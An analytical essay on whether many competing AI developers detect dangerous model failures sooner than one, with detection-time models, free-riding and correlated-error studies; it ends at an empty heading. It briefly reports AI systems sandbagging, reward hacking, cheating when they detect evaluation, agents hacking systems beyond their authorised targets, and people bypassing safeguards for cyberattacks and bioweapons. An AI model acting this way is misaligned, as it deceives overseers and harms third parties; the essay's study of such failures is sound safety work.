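# Does a plural AI industry detect dangerous model failures faster than a concentrated one?

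## What is being compared: failures, detection and market structure

A few companies build the most capable AI models, which sometimes do dangerous things their developers did not intend. AI governance researchers ask whether several competing developers find such failures sooner than one developer, or a very small number, would. Several might, because one developer can catch what another misses, but competitors also hurry and keep secrets from each other. The answer depends partly on what "find" and "several" mean.

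### Dangerous model failures

A dangerous model failure is behaviour of an AI model, or a gap in its safeguards, that causes serious harm or could plausibly do so. This includes near misses but not ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date in a summary.

The most familiar kind of failure is a safeguard that people can bypass. A developer trains its model to refuse certain requests and adds filters to catch others, but someone finds a wording that gets through. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists a report of 10 September 2026 in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described "bad actors" who had repeatedly got past its safeguards. Their purposes included cyberattacks, mass surveillance and work on bioweapons.

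A model can also deceive the people who use or test it. One form of deception is sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a task than it can. This matters for safety because a model that underperforms on a test of hacking skill may go on sale with safeguards meant for a weaker one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, told users of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to worry about sandbagging and about reward hacking, where a model pursues a high score and neglects what the user wanted. OpenAI's safety document for that model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on deception.

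Agents, which are models that act through software with little supervision, sometimes act outside their task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety evaluation. OpenAI learned from this what to test for, and built a test that sets a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, did so in 0% of cases.

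### From occurrence to repair

"Detecting" a failure covers several events, and months can pass between them:

- *Occurrence*: the model first behaves in the dangerous way, or the faulty safeguard first goes into use.
- *First detection*: somebody, anywhere, recognises that the failure exists.
- *Disclosure*: somebody tells people outside the developer, whether the public, a regulator or rivals.
- *Industry-wide detection*: every developer whose models have the failure knows of it.
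- *Repair*: those developers change their models or safeguards so that the failure stops.

The detection lag is the time from occurrence to detection, so it has two values, one for each kind of detection.

Real cases do not always follow this order, since disclosure may come after repair or never. The first person to detect a failure may also be a criminal who finds a way round a safeguard and exploits it for months before the developer notices. Published dates can also leave the time of detection unclear. According to Millar's chronology, Google announced on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. That gap of about four months between occurrence and disclosure is equally consistent with Google noticing within a day and staying silent or noticing in September and announcing it at once.

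An invented example shows how "faster" can be true of one stage and false of another. Suppose five developers' models all have the same gap in their safeguards from day 0. The quickest developer notices on day 10 and keeps quiet, and the slowest notices on day 200. In a concentrated industry, a single developer has the same gap and notices it on day 40. The five-developer industry is 30 days faster to first detection and 160 days slower to industry-wide detection. If the quickest developer instead tells the other four on day 12, the five-developer industry is faster on both measures, even though no developer's testing has improved.

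If there is only one developer, the whole industry counts as having detected a failure as soon as that developer notices it, even if the developer discloses nothing. A monopolist can therefore get a perfect score on this measure without telling any regulator.

A short detection lag also does not guarantee little harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that when finance, healthcare and other critical sectors rely on a few general-purpose models, a problem in one model can cause failures across whole sectors. Each day of delay does more harm when everyone depends on the same model, so a concentrated industry could detect a failure sooner and still suffer more from it.

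### Who counts as a developer

A plural industry has several independent developers building models of similar ability, while a concentrated industry has a single developer, or very few, building all the most capable models. Developers must actually be independent for an industry to count as plural. The essay *AI centralization and the one ring* raises the worry that a small number of projects could collude, which would bring back much of the danger of one dominant project.

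"Similar ability" is harder to define, and how plural the industry of late 2026 looks depends on the measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead on most tests of ability. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. On a harder set of professional tasks, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9%. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI tie on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, and calls the frontier a two-horse race.

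Users see it differently. In the blind votes that the Arena website collects, as IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported for the week of 16 to 22 November, Google held the top three places, Meta came fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. (Three places for one company is also a reminder to count developers and not models.)

Another group of models trails the leaders by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best models whose trained parameters anyone can download and measured how long before 3 December a public closed model had first reached the same score. The gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that when Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it even passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index,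 as well as models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta.

The number of developers to count depends on the failure. If a failure appears only in models above a certain ability, only developers who have reached that ability can find it in their own models, which for the newest failures means two or three companies. Perhaps ten could find a weakness that models have had for years.

These figures also concern public models. Developers run stronger ones internally, and Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who warn that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on such systems. Usually only one developer can look for failures in an unreleased model, however many companies compete in the market.

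Several other numbers are easy to confuse with the number of developers:

- *Users.* One developer can have a billion users, and their complaints and logs may reveal more than those of ten developers with a few million each.
- *Third-party evaluators.* These are organisations outside the developer that test its models, such as the nonprofit METR or the UK AI Security Institute. A monopolist could admit a dozen of them, and ten rivals could admit none.
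- *Suppliers.* Developers buy chips, computing time and sometimes the tests themselves. Several developers that buy the same tests may miss the same things.

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* uses two terms from economics to describe market structure. Horizontal integration joins companies that make the same product, while vertical integration joins a company to its suppliers. The question about detection concerns horizontal integration.

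### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose five developers, each with 500 safety testers, find a failure sooner than one developer with 500. The reason may be only that they have 2,500 testers in total. A fair comparison would give the single developer the same total testing effort, to show whether dividing that effort among separate firms speeds up detection.

The models compared must also be equally capable, because capability affects how hard they are to test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models have begun to cheat more on evaluations and to learn when they are being evaluated (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). A strong model may hide a failure that a weak one would show at once. If the plural industry had weaker models, its quick detections would be weak evidence about the effect of market structure.

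Pace of release is awkward to hold fixed in this comparison. Some outside testers told Axios that they used to get weeks with a model before its release and now get days, and any industry that releases that quickly will catch fewer failures beforehand. Holding the pace fixed isolates the effect of dividing up the search for failures, but it also leaves out what critics of competition regard as its main effect, that rivals rush. The heads of rival AI companies called for restraint in September 2026, but Martin argued in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. The controlled comparison therefore answers a narrower question than whether the world should want more AI companies. Answering the wider question would mean including both the rush to release and any extra testing that competition pays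 for.

### The case for several developers

The argument that a plural industry detects dangerous failures faster rests on four premises:

1. Several developers search more than one developer would, or search in different ways.
2. They test each other's models.
3. What one developer finds reaches the rest.
4. A developer gains more by revealing failures than by hiding them.

*Conclusion:* a plural industry detects dangerous model failures sooner than a concentrated one.

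If total testing effort is fixed, the "search more" part of premise 1 no longer applies, and the premise depends on "search in different ways". That part does not hold where developers share a blind spot, meaning a failure that none of their tests would find because the tests are alike.

Premises 1 and 3 together apply to common failures, those that models from several developers share. One developer finds the failure in its own model, and the others hear of it and check theirs. This doesn't work for a failure that only one company's model has, because other developers can't find it by searching their own models. Rivals can then help only through cross-firm testing (premise 2), in which a developer runs safety tests on a rival's model.

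Premise 4 supports premise 3, at least where no law compels disclosure. But even developers willing to share findings may hesitate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the leading companies that working with competitors could bring antitrust scrutiny. Whether findings spread depends partly on the incident-sharing regime, meaning the laws, agreements or habits by which failures become known and are reported to others.

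No single author defends all four premises in this form, but each has its advocates. The technologist Ramez Naam is the most direct about premise 2. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he says he would love to see the whole community "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He is expressing a hope, so this isn't evidence that companies already do it. He also says his preference for plural AI would change if he came to believe that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

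Rinehart's *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) comes closest to premise 1. Rinehart adopts the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's idea that safety is mostly unknown in advance and societies have to search for it. He argues that pressure to release models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for that search. His example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception or sabotage. Misalignment scores on Petri fell during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Rinehart adds that xAI, Elon Musk's company, is "a different story altogether", so competition did not discipline every company. The falling scores show that models behaved better on a test, but not that rivals find failures sooner than a monopolist with the same tools would.

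Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the fullest comparison of the two structures. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Forethought argues that competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research so as to look responsible, and that merging them would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. These arguments bear on premises 2, 3 and 4, but detection speed is a side argument in the paper. Forethought calls the overall merits of centralisation very unclear, and tentatively prefers several projects because it fears concentrated power.

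### The case for one developer

One argument for concentration is that a single developer has all the logs. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and an analyst needs to see five instances before suspecting a pattern. A developer that handles every conversation will see five instances after about 50 million conversations. If the same traffic is split evenly among five developers that share no information, each will have seen about one instance by then and might dismiss it as a fluke.

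A single developer also has no competitors pushing it to hurry. AI Impacts outlines the argument that a company with a clear lead and a concern for safety could move cautiously, whereas several leading companies might take less care in order to get ahead. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. Both arguments are about care in general, but they apply to detection because testing is one of the things a hurried company cuts. The first argument also assumes that the leader is cautious, and a market with one developer has no alternative if that developer is not.

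A single developer need not fear that admitting a failure will send customers to a competitor, or that describing it will reveal to a rival how its model works. It may still want to hide failures from regulators, courts and the public, and the absence of rivals makes this easier, since rivals are among the few outsiders with the skill to detect them. However, more models would also mean more failures to detect. A reader who replied to Naam, in *Two AI futures to choose from*, objected that a world of many models "opens up more possibilities of disaster too". A plural industry could find each failure sooner and still have more undetected failures at any given moment, if it produced them quickly enough.

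## How the number of developers affects detection time

A simple model shows how large the advantage of several developers might be, and which assumptions it depends on.

Suppose that a common failure is present in every developer's model from the same day. There are n developers searching independently, and each encounters the failure at random, λ times a year on average. A developer that has searched for 300 days without encountering the failure is no closer to doing so than on its first day, so the search is more like waiting for a rare conversation to turn up than working through a checklist. Each developer's average wait is 1/λ years.

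### First detection and industry-wide detection

Together, n developers encounter the failure n times as often as one developer does, so the mean time to first detection is 1/(nλ). For five developers with λ = 1 per year, that is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

Industry-wide detection takes much longer if nobody shares. After the first developer finds the failure, n − 1 developers are still looking, and the average wait for the next of them is 1/((n − 1)λ). Then n − 2 are looking, and so on down to the last one, which needs another 1/λ on average. The total is

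(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) / λ

For five developers with λ = 1, the waits are 0.2, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1 year, which add up to 2.28 years. The wait for the slowest developer is nearly half of that total. A single developer with the same λ needs one year on either measure.

These figures, however, give the five developers five times the total effort of one. The total stays fixed if the effort that gives one developer a rate of 1 a year is divided equally among five. If the rate is proportional to effort, each of the five then encounters the failure once in five years on average. The first detection still takes one year on average, the same as for the single developer. But if none of them shares its findings, it takes an average of 11.4 years before all five know about the failure.

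With proportional returns, then, dividing the effort gains nothing. At best, if developers share every finding at once, five are as fast as one.

### Diminishing returns

Several developers can detect failures faster than one if effort within each developer has diminishing returns. We can model a developer's detection rate as its effort raised to the power a, where a is between 0 and 1 and the single developer's total effort is set to 1. If a = 1, the detection rate is proportional to effort. If a = 0.5, a developer needs four times as many testers to find failures twice as fast.

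Each of n developers then has effort 1/n and a rate of (1/n)^a. If their methods differ enough for their encounters to stay independent, the rates add up to n × (1/n)^a = n^(1−a). With a = 0.5, five developers together find failures 2.24 times as fast as one developer with the same total effort.

| Industry | Mean time to first detection | Mean time until all know, without sharing |
|---|---|---|
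| One developer | 1 year | 1 year |
| Five, each with as much effort as the one | 0.2 years | 2.28 years |
| Five sharing out the same total effort, proportional returns | 1 year | 11.4 years |
| Five sharing out the same total effort, a = 0.5 | 0.45 years | 5.1 years |

Some evidence of diminishing returns comes from AI models that look for security flaws in software. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) ran ten small models four times each over source files containing 95 known flaws. On average, one pass found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four, so the three further passes added less than half as many as the first. Using different models helped a little more than rerunning one. Four passes of the best model found 65 flaws, while one pass from each of the four leading models together found 68 on average.

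Variety produced a modest gain of three extra flaws. This result doesn't give a value for *a*, because a fixed set of 95 flaws runs out as the searchers work through it, and because finding bugs in code differs from finding dangerous behaviour in a model. The figure of 2.24 is therefore an illustration. The experiment does support the general form of the assumption, which is that repeating the same kind of search finds fewer and fewer new flaws, while a different kind finds some that the first missed.

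If all five developers ran identical tests in the same order, each with a fifth of the effort, the result would reverse. They would all find the failure at the same moment, after 2.24 years on average, which is later than a single developer would find it. Real searchers are not this uniform, but they do duplicate work. Stenberg (2026), who maintains the widely used data-transfer software curl, lists duplicates among the burdens on the project in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. They occur because more than one person runs the same tools on curl. The model shows how much detection time depends on the similarity of AI developers' tests, but how similar those tests are is an empirical question.

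A single developer could also split its staff into five teams, tell each to work differently and get the same factor of 2.24, without having to publish anything. So in the model, separate companies have an advantage only if they search more differently than separate teams under one management would. The *HoF-Bench* experiment suggests they might. One company, AISLE, ran the whole experiment, but it got its variety from ten models made by five developers: OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. AISLE would have had less variety available in an industry with one developer.

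### How much developers must publish

So far the developers have shared either everything or nothing. Now suppose that each time a developer encounters the failure, it publishes it with probability d. A developer that encounters the failure in March and doesn't publish may encounter it again in August, and would again publish with probability d. Once any developer publishes, every other developer checks its own model and immediately finds the failure there.

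Encounters across the industry arrive at a rate of n^(1−a) a year, so published ones arrive at a rate of n^(1−a) × d. The single developer takes a year and has nobody to tell. A plural industry therefore reaches industry-wide detection sooner when

n^(1−a) × d > 1

With five developers and a = 0.5, the break-even value of d is 1/2.24, or about 0.45. If the developers publish more than about 45% of their encounters, the plural industry is faster both to first detect a failure and to make every developer aware of it. If they publish less, first detection is still faster, but it takes longer for every developer to learn of the failure.

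The formula slightly overstates the break-even because all five developers sometimes find the failure themselves before anyone publishes. Correcting for this lowers the break-even only from 0.447 to 0.444. The correction is larger with two developers, roughly the number that lead the frontier on some measures, where it lowers the break-even from 0.71 to 0.66. With or without the correction, two developers must be considerably more open than five to beat a monopolist.

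This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly the value of a. If a is 0.8 instead of 0.5, large teams lose less from their size, and five developers must publish 72% of their encounters to match a single developer. As a approaches 1, that share approaches 100%.

The break-even also depends on the assumption that developers decide afresh whether to publish each time they encounter a failure. A company may instead have a fixed policy, so that if it conceals a failure once, it conceals it for good. Lawsuits and lost customers give companies reasons for such a policy. If d is the chance that a given developer's policy is to publish, the break-even for five developers rises to about 0.57. At d = 0.45, there is a 5% chance that all five stay silent, and detection then takes 5.1 years on average. There is a larger chance that only one developer publishes and that it is slow to find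 the failure.

The assumption that everyone finds the failure as soon as anyone publishes also favors the plural industry, because a vague notice may not let a rival reproduce the failure in its own model. So d should be the probability of publishing something that others can use.

Finally, the pressure to release quickly may reduce the total effort, which the comparison holds fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer risks losing market share if it delays a release for more testing.

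If competition leaves only a fraction f of the original testing effort, the combined detection rate in the model becomes f^a × n^(1−a). With five developers and a = 0.5, competition would have to remove 80% of all testing before first detection became slower than under one developer. Industry-wide detection would lose its advantage after a smaller cut, about 44% if developers publish 60% of their encounters.

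### Free-riding on other developers' search

A developer that expects its rivals to share the common failures they find has less reason to pay for its own search. Economists call this free-riding and have studied it in games where several players search for the same thing.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) provides the standard model. Each player divides its resources between a safe option, which pays a known amount, and a risky one, which is either good for everyone and pays out at random times, or bad for everyone and never pays. The players don't know at first whether the risky option is good, but they see each other's choices and results, so they all find out as soon as one of them succeeds. The longer they try it without success, the more pessimistic they become. The paper's examples are drug trials and oil exploration. For AI developers,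 the safe option might be ordinary product work, and the risky one a line of testing that may uncover a failure.

Players who cooperate should keep searching until their shared belief that the option is good falls to a cut-off. Keller and colleagues calculate it as

μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

where N is the number of players, s is the safe payoff, g is the average payoff of a good risky option, and μ measures impatience (the discount rate divided by the rate of successes). The cut-off falls as N rises. With more players to benefit from a success, it is worth pursuing a less likely one.

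Players who maximize only their own payoff don't do this. If strategies depend only on the current belief, the game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which every player stops searching at the same cut-off as a player searching alone. The total amount of search before they give up is therefore the same for any number of players.

For example, suppose s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, and the players start with a belief of 1/2 that there is something to find. A lone player stops searching when the belief falls to 1/3, while five cooperating players continue until it falls to 1/7. If there is something to find, the lone player finds it 50% of the time and the five cooperating players find it 83% of the time. Five players who free-ride find it no more often than the lone player does.

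This lends some support to holding total effort fixed, since extra players don't increase the total amount of search in this equilibrium. But when the players are optimistic, they all search full time, so five finish the same amount of search sooner than one. They start to free-ride when success looks unlikely. That is a concern for AI because a failure that testers think improbable may still be among the most harmful.

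Later work on these games qualifies the result, but the basic incentive remains. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), adding players never makes any one player search more. Total search rises where everyone searches full time and falls where players split their resources. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) gave two players unequal search technology. Total search was again the same in every equilibrium of the kind they studied, though its expected speed differed.

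Other forces work against free-riding. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, found an "encouragement effect", in which a player searches more now because this brings forward others' later searches. The effect disappears in the game of Keller and colleagues, where a single success settles the question and the player who succeeds has nothing more to learn from others. Players can also respond to shirking if their strategies depend on the whole history of play and not just on the current belief. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) studies equilibria with such strategies, some of which remove the inefficiency. AI companies could use these strategies only if each knew how much its rivals were testing, and they rarely know this.

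Secrecy can also raise effort. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) models two players who see each other's choices but not each other's results. A player who sees the other keep searching can't tell whether the other has succeeded or is persisting without success, so it stays more hopeful than it would if it knew of the other's failures. The players always search at least as much as they would if results were public. When neither randomises its choices, they search at least as much as would be best for the pair, and at most twice that amount.

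So publishing more raises d, which spreads each finding faster, but it may also reduce total search effort. The break-even condition treats d and total effort as independent, so it probably slightly overstates the benefit of openness. The drop in effort should be smaller in AI than in these games, because a developer can free-ride only on the search for common failures.

### Estimating what nobody has found

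With findings from separate searchers, researchers can also estimate how many failures nobody has found, which they can't do from a single list. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology, where biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many animals in a second catch already have marks.

Suppose one searcher finds 40 flaws in a model, another finds 30, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The first searcher found 20 of the second's 30 flaws, or two thirds. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the first searcher found about two thirds of them, so the total is about 60. Together the two searchers found 50, which leaves about 10 unfound.

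*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the general formula for software inspection. The estimated number of defects that both inspectors missed is the number only the first found, times the number only the second found, divided by the number both found. Here that is 20 × 10 / 20 = 10. A larger overlap between the inspectors' findings suggests that fewer defects remain.

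Both searchers must look for the same flaws. Two developers that each test their own model do this only for flaws that both models share, unless they also test each other's models. The set of flaws must also stay the same, which is hard to ensure when developers update their models between tests.

More seriously, the method's estimate is too low when the searchers are similar. One reason is that failures in a shared blind spot appear on neither list, so no calculation from the lists can recover them.

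The formula can also underestimate the total without a blind spot, if some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose that a model has 100 flaws, and that each of two searchers has a 0.9 probability of finding any one of the 50 easy flaws and a 0.1 probability of finding any one of the 50 hard ones. Each searcher then finds about 50 flaws, and about 41 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 61. The searchers have found 59 between them, so they conclude that about 2 remain, when the true number is 41.

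Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count cases of a disease from overlapping records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes hospital practitioners who code a diagnosis in one database and are often also responsible for reporting it to another. A case in one database is then more likely to be in the other, which makes the estimated total too low. Two AI developers that buy the same test suite would create much the same problem. The review recommends using at least three sources, because the dependence between sources can't be measured with only two.

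Tests on real software inspections suggest that the method needs even more searchers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) applied several versions of it to eight documents with a known number of defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even a version designed to allow for some defects being harder to find typically gave estimates 27% too low. On this evidence, an industry with two or three leading developers is too small to rely on the method, though it could bring in outside evaluators as extra searchers.

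When searchers look in different places, the formula instead gives too high a total. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test in which the company Echo had three AI models scan the same software. They found 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were found by one model only, 20 by two and one by all three. If the models found roughly equal numbers, each found about 48 and each pair shared about 8. The formula then gives an estimate of nearly 300 issues, about 175 of them unseen. But this estimate is too high if each model specialises in a different kind of flaw, because the small overlap is then partly due to specialisation.

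Software researchers disagree about how far to trust such estimates. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed having three or more independent teams attack the same software, because the resulting estimate would help settle whether vulnerabilities are rare enough for each repair to matter. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects using the method with fuzzing, which runs a program on automatically generated inputs until it crashes. The crashes aren't statistically independent, and it is often unclear whether two of them come from the same flaw. Telling flaws apart is likely to be harder in AI models, because two differently worded prompts may or may not exploit the same weakness.

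A monopolist can still make some estimates of how many flaws it has yet to find. *STADS* (2018) treats the flaws that fuzzing discovers like species in a survey, and uses the number of rare ones to estimate how many remain. If a tester has seen many of its flaws only once, there are probably many more to find. This method needs only one searcher, but it covers only the flaws within that searcher's reach. A second searcher that works differently can find flaws that the first would miss.

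The overlap method requires developers to compare lists, so it depends on what they disclose. Withholding findings at random does little harm. If both searchers in the first example published a random half of their flaws, the lists would have 20 and 15 entries with about 5 in common, and the estimate would still be 60. But the estimate becomes misleading when developers withhold the same kind of flaw. If every developer publishes its minor failures and conceals its dangerous ones, the lists will overlap well and the estimate will look reassuring, but it will count only minor failures.

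## Whether developers share failures and blind spots

The calculations so far assumed that every developer's model has the same failure and that the developers search for it in different ways. If developers resemble each other, the first assumption may hold while the second does not. Similar models have failures in common, so one developer's discovery is useful to all of them. But developers who run similar tests also share blind spots, and they may all miss the same failure.

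### When a second developer helps

Suppose five developers each run tests that have a 50% chance of catching a given failure in their own model. If all five models have the failure and the tests work independently, the chance that at least one developer catches it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If all five run identical tests, the chance is still 50%. It is also 50% if only one developer's model has the failure, because the other four are testing models that don't have it.

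| | Tests differ | Tests are alike |
|---|---|---|
| All five models have the failure | 97%, and the finder can warn the rest | 50%, because all five find it or none does |
| One model has the failure | 50%, or 97% if rivals test that model too | 50%, even if rivals test that model too |

A plural industry has the largest advantage when different developers' models share the same failures but the developers use different tests. In any other case, five developers do no better than one if they don't test each other's models.

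Developers whose models share failures usually share blind spots too, because similar developers tend to build similar models and test them in similar ways. Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago.

### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams each write their own program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and acts on the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, most of them will very rarely fail on the same input.

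Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail on the same inputs. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the main trial of a million. Six versions never failed in the trial, and even the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently.

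About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The students had not copied from each other, and some of the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing may remove individual mistakes more readily than common ones. If that holds for AI, the failures that survive each developer's testing will tend to be ones its rivals share.

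The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that voting depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults differ. The six-version experiment had not tested this. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test it on 20 other programs, and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

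Knight and Leveson concluded that the versions of this program did not fail independently, so reliability forecasts that assume independence may be too optimistic. Some critics thought the paper claimed more than this, but Knight and Leveson did not conclude that extra versions are useless.

In their reply, they also argued that the mistakes programmers are likely to make are ones that the people writing the test data are likely to make too. Someone who forgets the 180-degree case when writing the program will probably not think to test for it. They cited a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the correlated failures.

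In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, running models from several companies, produced 48 versions that passed the acceptance test. Two or more versions failed together in 429 of a million cases, while 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

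Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single versions to 131 for groups of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 cases, while no group of three failed more than 419. Voting removed most errors that only one version made, but it could not correct an error that most of a group shared.

### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models make the same mistakes. It compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13%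 by chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most answers simply by being right. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The measure is 0 for models that agree no more than this. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

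Neither study's main measure accounts for some questions being harder than others. Two models may both fail a question because it is hard, rather than because they were built in similar ways. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the HELM study, reanalyses that study's data with an estimate of each question's difficulty. With this adjustment, most of the excess similarity shrank, and some became slightly negative.

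That could mean the models were never unusually alike. But they may still share weaknesses, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own mistakes, and questions that expose a shared weakness will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the similarity almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They could not tell which explanation was right.

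If every developer's tests miss a failure, it goes undetected whether the cause is that the failure is hard to find or that they all bought the same tests. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Different training data might reduce shared failures that come from shared data, but it would not make a hard problem easier.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks to test whether more varied models share fewer errors. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers together, because texts with similar patterns compress into less space. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, a drop of 48%. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected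 by chance, though the estimate of chance accounts for wrong answers that models in general tend to choose but not fully for differences in difficulty.

### Whether likeness grows with ability

On multiple-choice questions, more accurate models appear to share more errors, even when they come from different developers. Goel and colleagues found this trend, and in the HELM data accuracy affected shared errors more than company did. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others on wrong answers about 5 percentage points more often, while two models from the same company agreed only about 2 points more often than two from different companies.

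Studies of other tasks, by contrast, found that stronger models' errors were less alike. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but the stronger models' failures were more distinctive. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of the two best, a Claude and a Gemini model. Errors within a group of weaker models correlated at 0.90.

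The format of the test may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may choose some wrong answers because they are closer to correct than others. A strong model's few remaining errors on a multiple-choice test could then be mostly near misses that other strong models would also choose. A program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. It is therefore too early to assume that developers' models must become more alike as they improve.

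Nogueira and colleagues also separated ordinary inputs from edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Pairs of programs shared failures more often than independence predicts, by 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. The increase is partly because each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests, and the same correlation produces a larger deviation when there are more tests, but some of it remains after allowing for that. This is some evidence against a plural industry detecting dangerous failures faster, since many of those failures also appear only in unusual conditions.

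These studies all measure wrong answers and software bugs, mostly in models well behind the leaders of late 2026. Attacks on models are closer to dangerous failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which inputs designed to defeat one model also defeated others, to the extent that the models shared structure. Some ways of bypassing safeguards also work on several developers' models. A developer that finds one therefore has reason to warn its rivals, because an attacker who finds it has reason to try it on their models too.

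### Why developers resemble each other

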